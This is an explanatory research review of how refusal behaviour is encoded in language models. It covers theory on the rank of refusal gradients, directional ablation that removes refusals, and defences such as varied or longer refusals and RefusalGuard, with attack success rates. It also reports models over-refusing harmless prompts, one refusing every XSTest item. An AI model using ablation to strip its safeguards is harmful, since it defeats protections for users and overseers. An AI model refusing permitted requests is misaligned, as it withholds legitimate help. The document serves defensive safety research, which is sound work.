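The lemma covers the target words, but the push on the activations also depends on what the model predicts. Suppose the vectors for "Sure", "I" and "No" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the model would start its reply to every harmful prompt with "Sure". Refusals that open with "I" push the activations along (−1, 1, 0), and refusals that open with "No" push them along (−1, 0, 1). These pushes have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both point away from "Sure". If the two openings are equally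 common, the pushes have a stable rank of only 1.33, although the vectors for the opening words have a stable rank of 2. With m equally common openings, the stable rank of the pushes is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.67 for five openings and never reaches 2, because every refusal trains the model away from the same compliant answer.

Labunets found a similar ceiling in OLMo by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from 1 to 16 openings and computing the gradients without training the model. At the last layer, the stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off, because the model's own predictions stayed the same.

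Ablation works best with directions from the middle layers, so the spread in the gradients also has to carry back to those layers. Labunets proves a bound for an idealised case in which the gradients for all prompts pass through the same linear map. The map can multiply or divide the stable rank by at most the square of its condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least it stretches any vector. With a condition number of 2 at each layer, the bound allows a factor of 4 per layer and 65,536 over eight layers, so it rules out very little. In all nine settings measured, the gradients had about twice the stable rank at a middle layer as at the last layer, with ratios from 1.9 to 2.5.

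### How well the gradients match the refusal subspace

If refusal training created the refusal directions, the changes from a single training step should resemble the differences between harmful and harmless activations. Labunets compared the two on seven sets of 60 harmful prompts. Their stable ranks were close, both around 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would allow up to 60.

Stable rank measures how much the largest direction dominates, so a stable rank of 2 does not mean that refusal has two dimensions. Suppose each harmful activation differs from the harmless average by a shared vector of length 10, plus scatter, also of length 10, that points in a different direction for each prompt. The shared vector accounts for half of the total squared length, so the stable rank is about 2, even if the scatter covers dozens of dimensions. Labunets notes that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly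 any direction controls refusal.

The average changes were also as expected. Training steps on the model's own refusals moved activations towards the refusal direction, mainly at the middle layer. The control steps, on random English words or on the answers the model gave after ablation, moved them away from it. This is not very surprising, because the model was already likely to refuse these prompts, so training it on almost any other first word would make refusal less likely.

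The remaining directions matched only partially. At the last layer, the changes from refusals overlapped with the refusal subspace more than the changes from either control did in every data set. At the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the data set than on whether the target was a refusal. The main axis of the changes there had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so about 31% of its squared length lay along that direction. Refusal training probably contributes to the direction, but these results leave much of its origin unexplained. They also come from a model that had finished training, so they show what one more step would do rather than what the original steps did.

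Labunets also compared released versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. The method found no refusal direction in the base model. It found one after supervised fine-tuning, and that direction stayed similar through the later stages. Ablating it removed far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages, although the stable ranks were about the same. Something besides stable rank must therefore affect how easily ablating one direction removes refusal.

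### Fine-tuning with varied openings

Labunets first tested the link to ablation without changing the model, by selecting groups of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused and varying how many different openings the refusals had in the original data set. Groups with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation increased harmful answers less in those groups. The effect on refusals was slight. Prompts whose refusals open differently may also differ more in topic or style, which could raise the stable rank by itself. This explanation is quite plausible because the model's own refusals had much less varied openings than those in the data set.

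The fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem by using the same prompts throughout. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, trained a separate copy of the model on each version, and stopped training when that copy refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more openings generally had a higher stable rank, mostly in the middle and late layers, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals.

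Labunets also tracked two of the models through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the model trained with 8 openings, and by at most 37.5 points in the model trained with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, the difference is seven questions. In both models the effect of ablation peaked early and then shrank as training continued, so the length of training mattered as well as the openings.

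This is the most direct evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easily one direction removes them. But it comes from training a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse harmless questions, using a very small synthetic data set. The theory covers only supervised training on the first word of a refusal. Refusals have many more words, and companies also use preference training and reinforcement learning.

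The result may mean that varied openings gave the model several directions that each support refusal, or that refusal still depends on one direction, which the difference in means locates less accurately when the activations are more scattered. Ablating several directions together, or searching for the best single one by gradient descent, would help distinguish these explanations, but Labunets tested only the difference in means. The paper describes varied refusals as unlikely to be a complete defence.

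### Longer refusals and repetitive data in other models

An earlier defence changed refusals more and had a larger effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then give an ethical reason. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused after one direction was ablated.

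| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 |

A refusal that starts with an overview of email spoofing will usually have different first words from one that starts with an overview of shoplifting, so the result fits Labunets's account. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions, but they did not measure the signal's rank. They compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same 4,289 harmful prompts paired with short refusals, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. The judge labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted a harmless overview that never reached a refusal as a refusal.

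Ablation damaged the retrained models more than the originals. It lowered the retrained Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original model's score fell from 47.5 to 46.8. This could mean that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities, or that the ablated direction was a poor one.

Real refusal data is repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured about 100,000 responses from each of three safety data sets and from a set of ordinary instructions. The second column gives the number of different two-word sequences as a share of all two-word sequences. Entropy is higher when a text uses more words, and uses them more evenly.

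| Responses | Distinct two-word sequences | Entropy of single words |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 4.8% | 9.18 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.3% | 10.05 |
| WildGuardMix | 15.2% | 11.11 |
| Ordinary instructions | 20.5% | 12.05 |

The paper's introduction presents the WildJailbreak figures as averages over all three safety sets, which overstates the gap. The figures also cover whole responses, while Labunets's lemma applies only to the first word.

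Liu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different amounts of safety data. They report that more safety data concentrated the variance of the activations in a few components and made the models refuse more harmless requests. Penalizing this concentration during training cut the rate of these refusals by 35 percentage points. These results support a link between refusal training and concentrated activations, but the experiment did not vary how repetitive the safety data was.

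A model can resist jailbreak prompts without greater spread in its refusal directions. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B against attacks that they kept updating as the model learned. The effective rank of the refusal directions stayed near 1.24 throughout. Early in training, a fixed set of attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, compared with 50% to 57% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning, but the adversarially trained model also refused every harmless prompt in XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. By the end of training, it refused 23% of them, and the ASR had risen to 25%. The study tested resistance to attacks in the prompt, so it doesn't contradict Labunets's result on ablation.

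### Drift during later fine-tuning

Refusal directions also change when someone fine-tunes a finished model for another purpose. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the difference in means during training. In every model, it rotated steadily away from the original direction. The rotation was fastest in the first pass through the data and was always strong in the layers near the output.

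Asif and Mohammadi Amiri looked for the same kind of drift in refusal cones. With the original cone of Llama 3.1 8B as a reference, they tracked three changes:

- whether activations on harmful prompts moved out of the subspace that the cone spans
- whether a cone extracted again from the fine-tuned model had rotated
- how much of each training update fell inside the original subspace

The paper measures rotation as 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new subspaces. If two planes share one axis and their other axes are 60° apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the rotation is 0.25. The table compares the model before fine-tuning with the last checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning and from RefusalGuard, the paper's method for preserving the cone.

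| Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activations and their part inside the subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Size of that part, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Rotation of the subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Share of the update inside the subspace | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

For harmful prompts, the largest of the components along the cone's four basis vectors also rose, on average, from 31% to 53% of the total under ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 35% under RefusalGuard.

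The starting cosine of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it implies that four directions out of 4,096 hold about 83% of an activation's squared length. The subspace may therefore include something that all prompts share, in which case some of the drift would have little to do with refusal. Repeating the measurements on harmless prompts would help settle this.

It is also unclear how much of the loss of refusal comes from drift. In the models that Lan and colleagues trained, ordinary fine-tuning rotated the directions more than adversarial training did but left the model less resistant to attacks, which is a counterexample to a simple link. Many things change steadily during fine-tuning, so a rise in both drift and harmful answers is weak evidence that one causes the other.

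The original model's refusal direction can also keep working after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edited one layer of a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on medical text so that the layer wrote more strongly along a refusal direction. The success rate of attacks that append nonsense strings fell from 31% to 4% with the original model's direction, but only to 25% with a direction computed from the fine-tuned model.

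Chhabra and colleagues also found that the layer's output along either direction fell by about a quarter after fine-tuning. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it must have come from earlier layers. In this model, the later layers still responded to the original direction but received a weaker signal. A newly computed direction can therefore drift even though the original one still controls refusal.

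### Preserving the original cone

RefusalGuard leaves the original model's weights alone and trains small edits to its activations. The training loss has two parts:

loss = task loss + λ × (squared length of the part of each edit inside the refusal subspace)

The method does not penalize edits outside the subspace, so the model can still learn there. λ sets how strongly the method protects the subspace. Du and colleagues had earlier used a similar penalty for a single direction. A moderate penalty reduced both drift and harmful answers, but a strong one hurt performance on the new task.

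Asif and Mohammadi Amiri first tested their method by fine-tuning models on ten harmful examples. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights and has no safety protection, and with two defences that change how a model represents harmful content. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | ASR, JailbreakBench | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instructions (OpenOrca) | Reasoning (ARC) |
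|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 75.0 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 70.5 |
| Circuit Breaker | 27.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| RepBend | 14.5 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| RefusalGuard | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

RefusalGuard was the safest of the four and had the lowest task scores. The same was true of two Gemma 2 models and two Qwen models, except that RefusalGuard came second of the four on one of Gemma 2 2B's two mathematics scores. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri attribute the lower scores to the limits on what the model can learn. That explanation is odd here, because ten harmful examples contain hardly any mathematics to learn. The edits may have damaged existing abilities instead.

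The downside was smaller when they fine-tuned the same model on harmless data, which is more common. The ASR columns give the range over three sets of harmful requests, and the accuracy is for the task in the first column.

| Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 34–39 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 33–38 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
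| Instructions (OpenOrca) | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

For most uses, lowering ASR by around 30 points is worth losing about 2 points of accuracy. Part of the gain over LoRA could come from editing activations instead of weights, but ASR also fell steadily as λ increased, so the penalty clearly helps. Testing a penalty on a random subspace of the same size would show whether the choice of subspace matters.

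The comparison doesn't include a method like Du and colleagues', which protects only one refusal direction. The results therefore support preserving the region around the original refusal directions, but they can't show that a model needs all the dimensions of the cone to keep refusing.
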